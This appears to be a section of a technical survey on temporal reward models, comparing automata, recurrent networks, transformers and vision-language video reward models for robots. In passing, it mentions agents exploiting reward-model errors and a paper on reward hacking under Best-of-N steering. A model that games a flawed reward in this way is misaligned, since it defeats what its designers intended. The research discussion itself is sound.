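Numeric rewards make counting much easier. If the agent receives 1 for each step in zone A and −1 for each step in zone B, its return is positive exactly when it has spent more time in A. No finite automaton can decide whether this requirement is met, but a reward machine with a single state can produce this Markovian reward, because the counting happens when the rewards are added up. The reward doesn't perfectly match the preferences of a judge who cares only whether the agent met the requirement. Such a judge is indifferent between a lead of 1 and a lead of 40, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula strongly favours the larger return. Giving a return of exactly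 1 for success and 0 for failure still requires a memory that can count.

Networks are better suited than automata to representing quantities that change gradually. In Early and colleagues' Charger task, the charge has 51 possible levels. An automaton needs a separate state for each level, while a recurrent network can store the charge as one number. If the charge could rise by any amount, no finite automaton could track it exactly, and a designer would have to round it.

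The theorems assume that each step arrives already labelled "at the key" or "washing", as a labelling function would provide for a reward machine. A monolithic model must infer these facts from coordinates or images, and a mistake there can make its output wrong even if the rest of the network represents the temporal rule perfectly.

The theorems also provide little information about how large each model must be. If an agent must leave twenty switches as it found them, a single automaton needs 2²⁰ states, more than a million, but a recurrent network needs only twenty hidden numbers. A designer could avoid the large automaton by running twenty small ones side by side. A recurrent network's memory can also be too small. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that linear recurrent networks do poorly on tasks that require recalling many earlier details, because their hidden state has a fixed size. A transformer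 can instead look back at the earlier steps directly.

### Which side can express more

A large enough recurrent network, such as an LSTM, can represent every rule that a finite automaton can. If its numerical precision can grow, it can also represent rules that no finite automaton can, such as one that compares the time spent in two zones.

Transformers and finite automata can each represent some temporal requirements that the other cannot. A transformer with enough precision can compare counts of any size, which no finite automaton can do. But a five-state automaton can track a ball hidden under one of five cups through any number of swaps, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. The same is true of Mamba.

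These limits matter less for short segments. A large enough network of either kind can represent any yes-or-no rule about strings of at most 100 symbols, even if it has to treat every string as a separate case. A network that did this would have no rule for strings of 101 symbols, whereas the two-state automaton for the switch works at any length.

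## Does training find the temporal rule, and does it hold on new trajectories?

A network that can represent a temporal rule may not learn it, because training only optimizes the weights to fit the labels, and many rules can fit the same labels. For example, if each step is k, t or n (at the key, at the treasure, or elsewhere), there are 88,572 possible strings of one to ten steps. If a judge marks 5,000 of them as good or bad, each of the other 83,572 could still be either, so 2⁸³⁵⁷² different rules agree with every label.

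*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. Since the data alone cannot determine which one a learning method chooses, the choice depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some rules over others. A network's bias comes from its architecture, starting weights and training method.

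### When every success is short

Suppose a network has to learn the key-and-treasure rule from trajectories scored 1 if the agent reached the treasure after the key and 0 otherwise. In every successful trajectory, the agent went straight from the key to the treasure and arrived within ten steps.

Suppose the network stores a 1 in a memory cell when the agent gets the key, then multiplies it by a forget gate f of 0.9 at each later step. The network predicts a score of 1 if the cell holds more than 0.3 when the agent reaches the treasure. After ten steps the cell holds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the network gets every training label right. After twelve steps it holds 0.28, and the network predicts as if the agent had no key. The correct rule needs f = 1, but the training error is already zero, so training doesn't raise f further. Training on one success with 100 steps between key and treasure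 would raise f to about 0.988 if the threshold stayed the same.

Trajectory length can also predict the label. If episodes stop at success and failures run until a time limit, the rule "the trajectory has at most ten steps" fits every label. But that rule would also give a score of 1 to a four-step clip of an agent standing in the hall.

Some orders of events are too rare to appear in the labelled data. If five events happen in random order, each order has a 1 in 120 chance, and a set of 100 labelled trajectories has a 43% chance of missing any given order. With six events, that chance is 87%. A gap of this kind probably caused the drifting memory in Early and colleagues' Key model.

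Methods that learn automata have the same ambiguity, but their bias can be easier to state. One exact method returns the smallest automaton that fits all the labels. "Treasure after key" needs three states and "at most ten steps" needs twelve, so this method would select the correct rule over the step limit. But if every agent that reached the treasure in the data had the key, "reached the treasure" fits the labels with only two states, and the method would select that incorrect rule instead.

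### Longer sequences than in training

Judges usually label short clips, while an agent acts for a whole episode. A reward model may therefore have to score sequences longer than any it was trained on. Correct behaviour on these longer sequences is called length generalisation.

Delétang and colleagues tested it with 20,910 models on 15 tasks, four of which a finite automaton can solve. Parity is the light-switch problem from the previous section. In cycle navigation, an agent on a ring of five positions moves forward, moves back or stays, and the network has to give the agent's final position. In modular arithmetic, the network has to compute the result of a calculation such as 1 + 2 − 4, counted in cycles of five. Even pairs amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols are the same.

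The training strings had 1 to 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500. Each network trained on a million batches of 128 freshly generated strings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the test strings for the best run of each network.

| Task | Guessing | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Parity | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
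| Cycle navigation | 20 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
| Modular arithmetic | 20 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |

The recurrent networks solved these tasks from every random starting point. When Delétang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a network trained on parity, they found four clusters, one for each combination of the answer so far and the latest symbol. Parity needs only two states, but the network had still learned something close to an automaton.

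The transformers also fitted the training lengths almost perfectly, so their low scores reflect a failure to generalise. Delétang and colleagues tried five options for encoding positions, including no encoding, and the table gives the best result. They suspect that positions beyond the training range produce activations unlike any produced in training. In a string-reversal task, the transformer's first-layer activations looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols, but completely different for strings of 150. The results also match the theory in the previous section, since even pairs is the only one of the four tasks that LTLf can express.

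Transformers do better when the network only has to count. In another task, bucket sort, the network must output the symbols of a string in sorted order, which requires counting how often each of five symbols occurs. The LSTM scored 99.3%, the transformer 91.9%, and the simple recurrent network 27.9%. A reward for spending more time in zone A than in zone B requires the same kind of counting.

These conditions favour learning a rule, because the networks saw 128 million strings with clean symbols and exact answers. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, trained their reward models on at most 1,000 comparisons. Even so, accuracy fell slightly as the strings got longer on some tasks that Delétang and colleagues counted as solved. They attribute this to small numerical errors that build up from step to step, which an exact automaton does not have.

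### What a transformer may learn instead

An automaton reads T events in T consecutive steps. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than there are events, so it cannot use one layer for each. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how a transformer can still track the automaton's states. It defines a shortcut as a network that reproduces these states exactly for sequences of length T, with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T.

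One kind of shortcut, which works for every finite automaton, treats each event as a function from states to states. In the switch example, a press exchanges "as found" and "changed", and any other event leaves both as they are. The first layer combines neighbouring events in pairs, so that two presses become "no change". The next layer combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so seven rounds cover 128 events. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of T.

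Parity has an even shallower shortcut, with a single layer. Attention counts the presses, and the rest of the layer converts the count into "odd" or "even". For longer sequences the conversion needs a wider layer, because it has to give the right answer for more possible counts. (This is why the result is compatible with the proof that no fixed one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths.)

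The conversion step shows how a shortcut can fail on longer sequences. A transformer trained on strings of up to 40 symbols learns that 38 is even and 39 is odd. No training string contains 41 presses, so the labels don't determine its answer for 41. A network that changes its answer at every press isn't limited to the counts seen in training.

In experiments with a wide variety of automata, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training leads transformers to learn shortcuts. These shortcuts generalised poorly to unseen lengths. The transformers also did worse than recurrent networks when supervision was limited. This is a concern for reward models, because a label for a whole trajectory provides much less information than the automaton's state after every event, which is what the models learn to output in the basic task of these experiments.

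Liu and colleagues also found a remedy. Transformers learned the step-by-step solution when they were trained to write down each state and use it to work out the next, with a bias towards recent steps. But this training requires knowing the correct states, and the main reason for using a monolithic reward model is to avoid having to work them out.

### An automaton learned from the same labels

A fair comparison gives the network and the automaton the same information. Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, did this with labelled strings. Their model, DeepDFA, is a recurrent network that gradually turns into an automaton as it trains. Its hidden state h is a list of probabilities, one for each automaton state. Every symbol x has its own matrix M[x], and the model computes

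new h = h × M[x], probability of accepting = h · v,

where v contains the probability that each state is an accepting one. For the switch, the matrix for a press has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so h = (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again.

Gradient-based training needs numbers that can change gradually, so the entries start out as fractions. If a row has the adjustable parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, its entries are

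entry j = exp(θⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(θᵢ/τ),

where τ is called the temperature. With parameters 1 and 0, the row is (0.73, 0.27) at τ = 1 and (0.99995, 0.00005) at τ = 0.1. Umili and Capobianco lower the temperature during training. At the end they read off an ordinary automaton at a temperature close to zero, and a standard algorithm merges any redundant states.

They generated random automata with 10, 20 or 30 states and used them to label strings. They then trained DeepDFA and several LSTMs and GRUs (a similar kind of gated recurrent network) on these strings. The table shows the results for automata that read three different symbols, with accuracies as percentages. The recurrent network column gives the architecture that did best on the longer strings.

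| States | Training strings | Training length | Length of longer strings | Recurrent network, training | Recurrent network, longer | DeepDFA, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 4,200 | 1–30 | 60 | 100 | 95.4 | 99.9 |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 1–30 | 60 | 100 | 69.3 | 99.9 |
| 30 | about 13,600 | 1–50 | 100 | 100 | 67.9 | 100 |

For automata with 20 or 30 states, the recurrent networks fitted all the training strings but got almost a third of longer strings wrong. Umili and Capobianco describe this as overfitting, and smaller networks did no better. With only two symbols, the recurrent networks scored about 98% or more on the longer strings, even for automata with 30 states.

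A rule with a tiny automaton can also be hard for these networks. The Tomita languages are seven standard test languages with automata of two to five states. The sixth has three states but is not star-free. After training on 3,423 strings of up to 30 symbols, six recurrent architectures averaged between 55% and 93% on strings of 60 symbols. DeepDFA scored 100% and found the correct three states in every run.

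Delétang and colleagues' recurrent networks solved tasks of this kind perfectly, so the architecture can learn such rules, but they trained on tens of thousands of times more strings. A few thousand labels seem too few for a general recurrent network to learn such a rule reliably, while DeepDFA's bias towards automata makes up for the shortage. That bias suits these tests particularly well because an automaton produced every label.

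DeepDFA still needs someone to translate raw states into symbols. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes this requirement. It places a neural network in front of a similar machine to turn each raw state into probabilities over symbols, and trains both parts together on the rewards the agent receives. In its tasks, the agent moves around a grid and has to visit certain items, some in a fixed order. In the harder tasks, it also has to avoid other items. The agent sees either its coordinates or a picture of the grid.

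Agents that used the learned machine's state as their memory generally collected more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent memory. The advantage was largest in tasks with items to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate penalty for touching a forbidden item, which gives the machine frequent and unambiguous feedback. Whether the machine had 5 or 30 states made little difference.

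This comparison is less informative about reward models than the one with strings. The recurrent network was part of the agent, and the results are curves of collected reward over five runs. These curves do not show how accurately either method had learned the rule. The machine was also trained on a reward at every step and was given the true number of symbols (five). With one score per trajectory, it would have had much less to learn from.

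### An automaton supplied in advance

Other experiments give one method the temporal rule and test whether this helps. They measure the value of prior knowledge, so if the automaton performs better, that does not mean automata are easier to learn.

In NeSyA (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024), a person writes the automaton and a neural network learns to recognise the predicates. One example rule is that a driver who is tired or faces a blocked road must not be going fast at the next step. Suppose that, for the first image, the network gives "tired" a probability of 0.8 and "blocked" a probability of 0.3. The probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, so the automaton moves to its "must not go fast" state with probability 0.86. If the network then gives "fast" a probability of 0.3 for the next image, the driver has broken the rule with probability 0.86 × 0.3, or about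 0.26. Every operation in this calculation is differentiable, so the network can learn to recognise "tired" and "blocked" from labels for whole sequences, without any labels for single images.

Manginas and colleagues compared NeSyA with an LSTM and a transformer on CAVIAR, a collection of staged surveillance videos. For each frame, the models had to decide whether two people were meeting, moving together or doing neither. The supplied automaton has three states and reads predicates such as "the first person is walking" and "the two people are close". The models trained on only eight sequences and were tested on three, with an average length of 411 frames. Training used a label for every frame rather than one for each trajectory.

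*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026), a later paper about the same model, repeats the test with the automaton built into DeepDFA. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed events and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. Each cell shows the training score followed by the test score, both averaged over ten runs. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights.

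| Model | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyA (automaton supplied) | 0.81 / 0.60 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.81 |
| DeepDFA (automaton supplied) | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.73 |
| LSTM | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.35 | 0.17 / 0.15 |
| Transformer | 0.72 / 0.40 | 1.00 / 0.68 | 0.97 / 0.78 |

The best test scores across the three rates are 0.85 for both models with the automaton, 0.78 for the transformer and 0.56 for the LSTM. Umili and colleagues write that no purely neural model exceeded 0.75, but their results include the transformer's 0.78. Picking the best rate this way relies on the test sequences. A practitioner with so little data would have to choose by training score, which would mean 0.0001 for all four models. At that rate, the transformer fits the training frames perfectly but trails by 0.17 on the test.

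The evidence is thin. With only three test sequences, most test scores vary by 0.10 to 0.21 between runs, and Manginas and colleagues advise caution. The two papers also list identical scores for NeSyA, the LSTM and the transformer, so the later paper adds a result for DeepDFA but does not confirm the others. The supplied automaton also generated the labels, so its temporal rule had to be correct.

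Umili and colleagues also built sequences from images of handwritten 0s and 1s and labelled them according to 20 common LTLf rules. The training set covered all 62 possible orders of the two symbols up to length 5. On sequences of 10 and 15 images, DeepDFA was more accurate than LSTMs, GRUs and transformers, and slightly more accurate than NeSyA. Rare orders cannot explain the networks' lower accuracy, because the training set included every order at the training lengths. The networks had to infer how each rule applies beyond five steps, whereas the supplied automaton already specifies this.

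A system with the right automaton can still misidentify which predicates hold. In a grid world like Dewidar and Umili's, Umili and colleagues gave agents the automaton but no labelling function, so the agents had to learn the predicates from rewards. When the reward rose with each stage of the task, they did almost as well as agents given the true labelling function, and better than agents with a recurrent memory. When the reward reflected only final success or failure, they did only slightly better than the recurrent agents on tasks without forbidden items.

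Suppose the task is to visit a pickaxe, a door and some lava in any order, with a reward only at the end. The reward shows that the last item visited was one of the three, but not which one. More successes would not identify which, because swapping "at the pickaxe" and "at the door" throughout leaves every predicted reward the same. A single score for a whole trajectory leaves the same ambiguity.

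### Where the network does better

Wrong labels cause the most trouble for exact automaton methods. These methods must fit every label, and fitting the wrong ones takes extra states. When Umili and Capobianco flipped 1% of the labels, their exact method ran out of memory on five of the seven Tomita languages and on all the random automata. For the other two languages, it returned automata with 12 and 10 states instead of 2 and 3. The best recurrent network for each language still scored above 99% on strings of 60 symbols.

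DeepDFA also tolerates wrong labels, because it doesn't have to fit every one. With 1% of labels flipped, it scored 100% on all seven languages, and on one of them it still scored 100% with up to 15% flipped. On random automata, it did better than automata extracted from recurrent networks for five of the six combinations of states and symbols. The exception was ten states and two symbols, where it averaged 93.6% and the extracted automata averaged 98.4%. Label noise is therefore a good reason to avoid exact methods, but only a weak reason to avoid automata altogether.

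Poorly chosen predicates are a more serious problem for an automaton. Suppose the judge wants the agent to fetch the key before the treasure and to move slowly while carrying it. If the only predicates are "at the key" and "at the treasure", a slow trajectory and a fast one can produce the same events in the same order, differing only in the number of steps between them. An automaton could use that number as a rough measure of speed, but it could not tell a slow agent from a fast one that took a detour. A network that reads positions at every step has the information to tell them apart, although it may not learn to use it.

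Adding predicates as a precaution increases the number of symbols DeepDFA needs, because it uses a separate symbol for each combination of predicates. The CAVIAR automaton uses nine predicates, which allow 512 combinations. Umili and colleagues reduced these to 32 by excluding impossible ones, such as a person walking and running at the same time. None of these experiments measures how much a network would gain from reading the raw states when a predicate is missing or corrupted.

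In CAVIAR, the automaton and the human annotators sometimes disagreed about when a meeting began and ended. Manginas and colleagues treated the human labels as noisy and used the automaton's labels for training and testing. But a reward model is meant to learn human judgements. A network trained on the human labels could have learned where people place the boundaries, which the fixed automaton could not do.

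## Do today's video reward models respect the order of events?

The LSTMs and transformers in the previous experiments started from random weights and usually learned one task at a time from exact positions and speeds. Most newer robot reward models start from a vision-language model, a network trained on huge collections of images and text. They take a video clip and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and return a preference, a success score or a curve of progress over time. One model can score many tasks, including some absent from its training data. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) surveys 114 methods that build on pretrained networks.

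### Comparisons without annotators

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare clips without collecting human comparisons. They used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, and kept five for testing. For each task they recorded expert clips, clips of random movement, and "medium" clips that stop once half of the task's stages are complete. In the training labels, expert clips beat medium clips, and medium clips beat random ones. A clip of the requested task also beats a clip of any other task, and two clips of the same wrong task tie.

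CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images with text, turns the frames and the instruction into lists of numbers. A transformer combines them, and the model averages the results to compute one score for the whole video clip. This score replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry formula.

On the five test tasks, VLP's preferences agreed with the true task reward in 97.4% of comparisons. But a model could reach that agreement without using the order of events, because a single late frame usually shows whether the drawer is open, the robot is only holding the handle, or neither. The description of the network also doesn't include a positional encoding for frames. Without one, a clip would get the same score with its frames in any order, much as in ARES.

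### Teaching a model that progress can fall

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) trained a model to predict progress at every frame of a video. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the target at frame t is t/T. If the video doesn't match the instruction, the target is 0 at every frame. The training data were about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot demonstrations.

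A model trained only on successes could learn that progress always rises. To prevent this, Zhang, Luo and colleagues play a demonstration up to some frame i and then run it backwards for k frames. A robot that has just grasped a cup then seems to let go of it and move away. With T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3, the targets are

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3.

For failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks, the rank correlation between the model's ordering and the correct one was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it.

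ReWiND also gives a position code only to the first frame, so the model can't predict progress from the frame number. When every frame had a code, the model's predictions for new demonstrations correlated better with time (0.85 instead of 0.79), but its ranking of attempts got worse (0.71 instead of 0.82).

Rewinding videos teaches a model that progress can fall, but doesn't teach it to use the past when judging progress. Each frame has the same target whether the video runs forwards or backwards, so a network with no memory could fit all the targets if every frame looked different.

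When frames look alike, rewinding can produce contradictory labels. Suppose trajectory A from the key-and-treasure example is a four-frame demonstration, and the camera shows the room but not whether the agent has the key. The targets for hall, key room, hall and treasure room are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Rewinding by one frame from the key room gives hall, key room, hall, with targets 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The same three images end with a target of 0.75 in the original clip and 0.25 in the rewound one. If both clips are equally common, the squared error for that last frame is smallest when the model predicts 0.5, which is wrong for both.

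### Final grades and a million trajectories

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to grade whole episodes from 1 to 5. Their 45,072 training examples come from Open X-Embodiment, where every episode is a success, and from RoboArena, where people scored robots' successes and failures. They created more failures by changing the instructions for successful videos or cutting the videos short. Without these artificial failures in training, the 4-billion-parameter model's average error on the test set rose from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. The 8-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models they tested.

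The grading rubric refers only to the final state, so an episode earns a 5 if that state satisfies all the requirements, regardless of how the robot reached it.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also started from Qwen3-VL but trained on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Robometer predicts progress and success at each frame, and also predicts which of two clips does the task better. The training comparisons pair successes with failures, right tasks with wrong ones, and normal clips with rewound or fully reversed ones. Failed attempts need no progress labels, because the model only has to learn that a success is better.

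Robometer reduces each clip to eight frames, always including the first and the current one. In a 60-second video, the frames are about 8.6 seconds apart. If the robot spends three seconds in a forbidden zone, the current frame shows this while it is happening. But when Robometer scores the whole video at the end, there is only about a 35% chance that any of the eight frames shows the robot in the zone.

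### Shuffled and reversed clips

The cleanest test of frame order concerns reward models for AI-generated video. For *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cut each of 1,000 clips into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in place. Both versions contain the same frames in a different order, and a reward model should prefer the original. People preferred it in every pair they judged. The best of the nine reward models did so in 60.8% of pairs, and six scored at or below the 50% expected from guessing, with ties counted as errors. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the model RoboReward and Robometer build on, scored 57.1%. Giving the models more frames raised their accuracy by only 1.5 points on average.

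Models that answer questions about videos have a similar weakness. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.1% on questions about causes and timing when the frames were in order and 40.0% when they were shuffled. After further training, the scores were 41.9% and 42.9%. Many tests would not reveal this weakness. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that sensitivity to frame order varies greatly between video benchmarks and is extremely low in one of them, VITATECS.

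Robot training might correct this weakness, especially if it includes reversed clips. Several robot benchmarks now test the direction of progress. RoboPulse, from *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), has 1,800 pairs of moments, balanced between progress and regression. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) introduces a successor, RoboPulse++, which labels intervals of video as rising or falling.

*Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) uses 240 of these intervals for a stricter test. A judge passes the test on a falling interval only if it answers "falling" when the frames run forwards and "rising" when they run backwards. This rules out judges that always give the same answer. A judge can still pass by comparing only the first and last frames, so the test doesn't show whether it follows the events in between.

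Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, tested models on 2,792 trajectories from 35 tasks, and their tests included reversed playback. They found that a model can track forward progress and remember earlier events well, yet respond poorly when progress is lost. In one example, the predicted value rises while the video runs backwards.

### Progress undone midway

Reversed video is an imperfect substitute for a real setback. A dropped cup rolling away doesn't look like a grasp played backwards. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels that decrease when the robot loses something it had achieved. They compared consecutive moments about a second apart and checked whether each model's score moved in the right direction. About nine in ten changes were increases.

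The table shows some of the 27 evaluators they tested. VLAC-Cut's training included failures and recoveries. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes a model that compares two moments and also receives earlier frames in order. GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The first column gives the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos, a common measure of quality for these models.

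| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Share of falls detected | Share of reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.000 | 0% | none reported |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.807 | 4.4% | 20.9% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4 billion parameters | 0.598 | 51.8% | 15.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.898 | 24.4% | 73.6% |

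The clock's perfect correlation shows that the usual measure reveals little about setbacks. Every model in the table either misses most falls or reports many that didn't happen. RoboReward's figure is low partly because it is designed to grade finished episodes, with five grades that are too coarse for small changes. Robometer does better on the clearest setbacks, detecting more than half of the falls in which the robot had fully achieved something and then lost it.

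### Steps in a fixed order

RRM-Bench-1K also includes videos in which the robot uses the wrong object or destination, leaves something out, or skips a step that had to come first. Most evaluators do worse on these videos than a rule that always answers "rising", on a measure that weights rises and falls equally. General-purpose models often notice when a robot drops something, but rarely when it neatly puts an object in the wrong place. Liang, Lin and colleagues explain that a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. They don't give separate results for steps in the wrong order.

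In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models estimate progress through longer tasks. In one of their 24 tasks, a robot puts three tubes in a rack in a set order. In another, it presses the same button eight times. The estimates of five reward models, including Robometer, were off by 15.6 to 31.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One model put progress at 78% with only one of the three tubes in place, and another gave nearly the same value after every button press. Even models with access to the entire history made such mistakes.

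When Zhang, Wu and colleagues supplied the current step and its correct place on the scale, the errors fell to between 3.4 and 6.7 points. They conclude that the models can estimate progress but lack the right context. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the middle of the current step would give an average error of about 5.4 points if the steps were equally long. The videos have 4.6 steps on average, so a typical step covers about 22 points. When each step started from the model's own estimate for the previous one, the errors ranged from 4.7 to 17.1 points.

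They then used a general-purpose vision-language model to identify the current step and left the scoring to an unchanged reward model. This cut the error by 63% and gave the reward model an explicit record of progress through the task, much like the state of a reward machine.

The robot performs the steps correctly in these tasks, so they don't show whether a model would penalize a wrong order. A model can also be too strict about order. RoboValue includes tasks with several valid orders, where a step should earn the same credit whichever order is used. Liu, Du and colleagues found that even otherwise strong models had trouble giving consistent credit on these tasks.

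### Progress towards a goal and rules about the path

A progress estimate measures how close the robot is to finishing and can recover after a setback, but a rule about the path stays broken once the robot violates it. Suppose a robot must fetch a box and must not cross a marked zone before the alarm is off. In one clip, it switches off the alarm, crosses the zone and fetches the box. In another, it crosses the zone first, then fetches the box and switches off the alarm. Both clips end with the box delivered and the alarm off, so both score 5 under RoboReward's rubric. An automaton would distinguish them because crossing too early would move it to a state it can never leave.

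A progress curve that falls during the forbidden crossing doesn't solve the problem. If the robot's reward at each step is the change in progress, the fall and the later recovery cancel out, as they would in RUDDER. If the reward is the progress value itself, as in ReWiND, the robot loses a few steps' worth of reward during a brief fall, which it may win back by taking a shorter route.

No benchmark appears to test whether a video reward model penalises a forbidden event that is followed by success. Liang, Lin and colleagues compare RRM-Bench-1K with twelve earlier benchmarks, and all thirteen target other qualities, such as progress, success, rankings and recovery. RRM-Bench-1K comes closest because it includes skipped steps, but it mixes them with other errors, such as wrong destinations.

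Some methods penalise unsafe behaviour, but only one moment at a time. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) prompt a vision-language model to give a low score, possibly 0, to frames that show a safety violation. They present the frames in random order and have the model judge each one separately. This prevents the model from using elapsed time as a measure of progress, but it also means the model can't check a condition like "before the alarm is off" unless the alarm's state is visible in the same frame.

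*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates safety from progress more clearly. A simulator predicts the next five steps of each candidate action and counts constraint violations, while a separate score measures progress. The two scores have equal weight, so enough progress can still outweigh a violation. The count also covers only those five steps, so it excludes earlier violations.

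### Does pretraining reduce the need for labels?

In the experiments with strings, recurrent networks often failed to learn a temporal rule from a few thousand labels. Pretrained models seem to avoid this problem, since VLP, ReWiND and Robometer can all score new tasks without any new labels. Pretraining clearly helps with recognising objects and goals. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues replaced Robometer's pretrained backbone with a larger version of ReWiND's network, its ranking of attempts in new settings fell from a correlation of 0.64 to 0.01. (The replacement was also much smaller than Robometer, with 500 million parameters instead of 4 billion.)

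However, general pretraining was not enough without robot data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned both Qwen3-VL and Robometer on the same 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections. The correlation for ranking attempts was 0.10 for Qwen3-VL and 0.80 for Robometer, which had already learned from a million trajectories. ReWiND also needed some examples from the robot's own surroundings. Without them, its ranking correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18.

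These models also learn mostly from labels generated automatically from simple assumptions: later frames of a success show more progress, experts do better than random movement, or a shortened video is incomplete. None of these assumptions covers forbidden events on the way to a goal. Even with a million such labels, a model may learn what a closed drawer looks like without learning that the drawer had to be closed before the robot moved.

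Writing the rule in the instruction is a more promising way to reduce the number of labels needed. A model that understood and applied "never cross the marked zone before the alarm is off" would need no labelled examples of that rule. However, the results on wrong destinations suggest that current models don't yet check even simpler instructions reliably. A direct test would be to fine-tune a pretrained reward model on a few hundred pairs of clips that differ only in the order of events, and compare it with a network trained from scratch on the same pairs. None of the studies described here did this.

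## What happens when an agent is trained on the learned reward?

An agent trained on a reward model that scores the order of events correctly can still carry them out in the wrong order. If the agent chooses its actions from the current state alone, it may lack the information about earlier events that determines its reward. Training also favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which can lead the agent into situations where the reward model is wrong.

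### A perfect reward and an agent without memory

Suppose the reward model for the key and the treasure is perfect. It outputs 1 each time the agent enters the treasure room after visiting the key room, and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only which room it is in, so on every visit to the hall it has the same probability p of going to the key room and 1 − p of going to the treasure room.

In a four-step episode, the agent leaves the hall twice. It succeeds only if it goes to the key room first and the treasure room second. Without memory, it chooses the key room with the same probability p each time, so it succeeds with probability p(1 − p). It never succeeds if it always makes the same choice, and it does best by choosing each room half the time, which works a quarter of the time. With one bit of memory, it would succeed every time.

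The loss is smaller when mistakes do little harm. In an episode with 100 room visits, an agent with memory fetches the key once and then collects 99 rewards. An agent without memory does best by choosing the key room one time in ten, and collects 81 rewards on average.

An agent without the hidden state may not even find the best policy available to it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps one value for each pair of state and action. Its value for "hall, go to treasure room" has to cover trips both with and without the key, so the value shifts whenever the agent's behavior changes. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) notes that Q-learning's guarantee of finding the best policy assumes Markovian rewards and transitions. In Early and colleagues' experiments, agents without the hidden state did poorly even when trained on the true reward.

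### Three ways to supply the missing fact

The reward model's LSTM already keeps a record of the past in its hidden state, and Early and colleagues added this state to the agent's observations. The learned reward then depends only on what the agent observes, so it is Markovian from the agent's point of view.

However, the agent also shares the reward model's mistakes. In the Key task, one model's memory drifted towards "has the key" while the agent stood in the treasure zone without it. An agent that reads this memory could learn to wait there instead of fetching the key, and it couldn't detect the error from its observations or reward. The reward model also has to keep running after training because the policy needs its hidden state.

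Alternatively, the agent can have its own recurrent network and learn what to remember. This works with any reward model, including a transformer, which has no small hidden state to share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions a project that gave separate memories to the policy and the reward model. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the agent's memory and policy together to maximise reward. On a range of non-Markovian tasks, this worked better than training the memory to make predictions. But the agent still has to discover by trial and error that the key matters.

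Umili and Capobianco point out that in a grid world with items to visit, the current image shows which item the agent is on but not which ones it has already visited. An automaton's state can supply that information directly. However, someone has to provide the labelling function, as *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) also notes.

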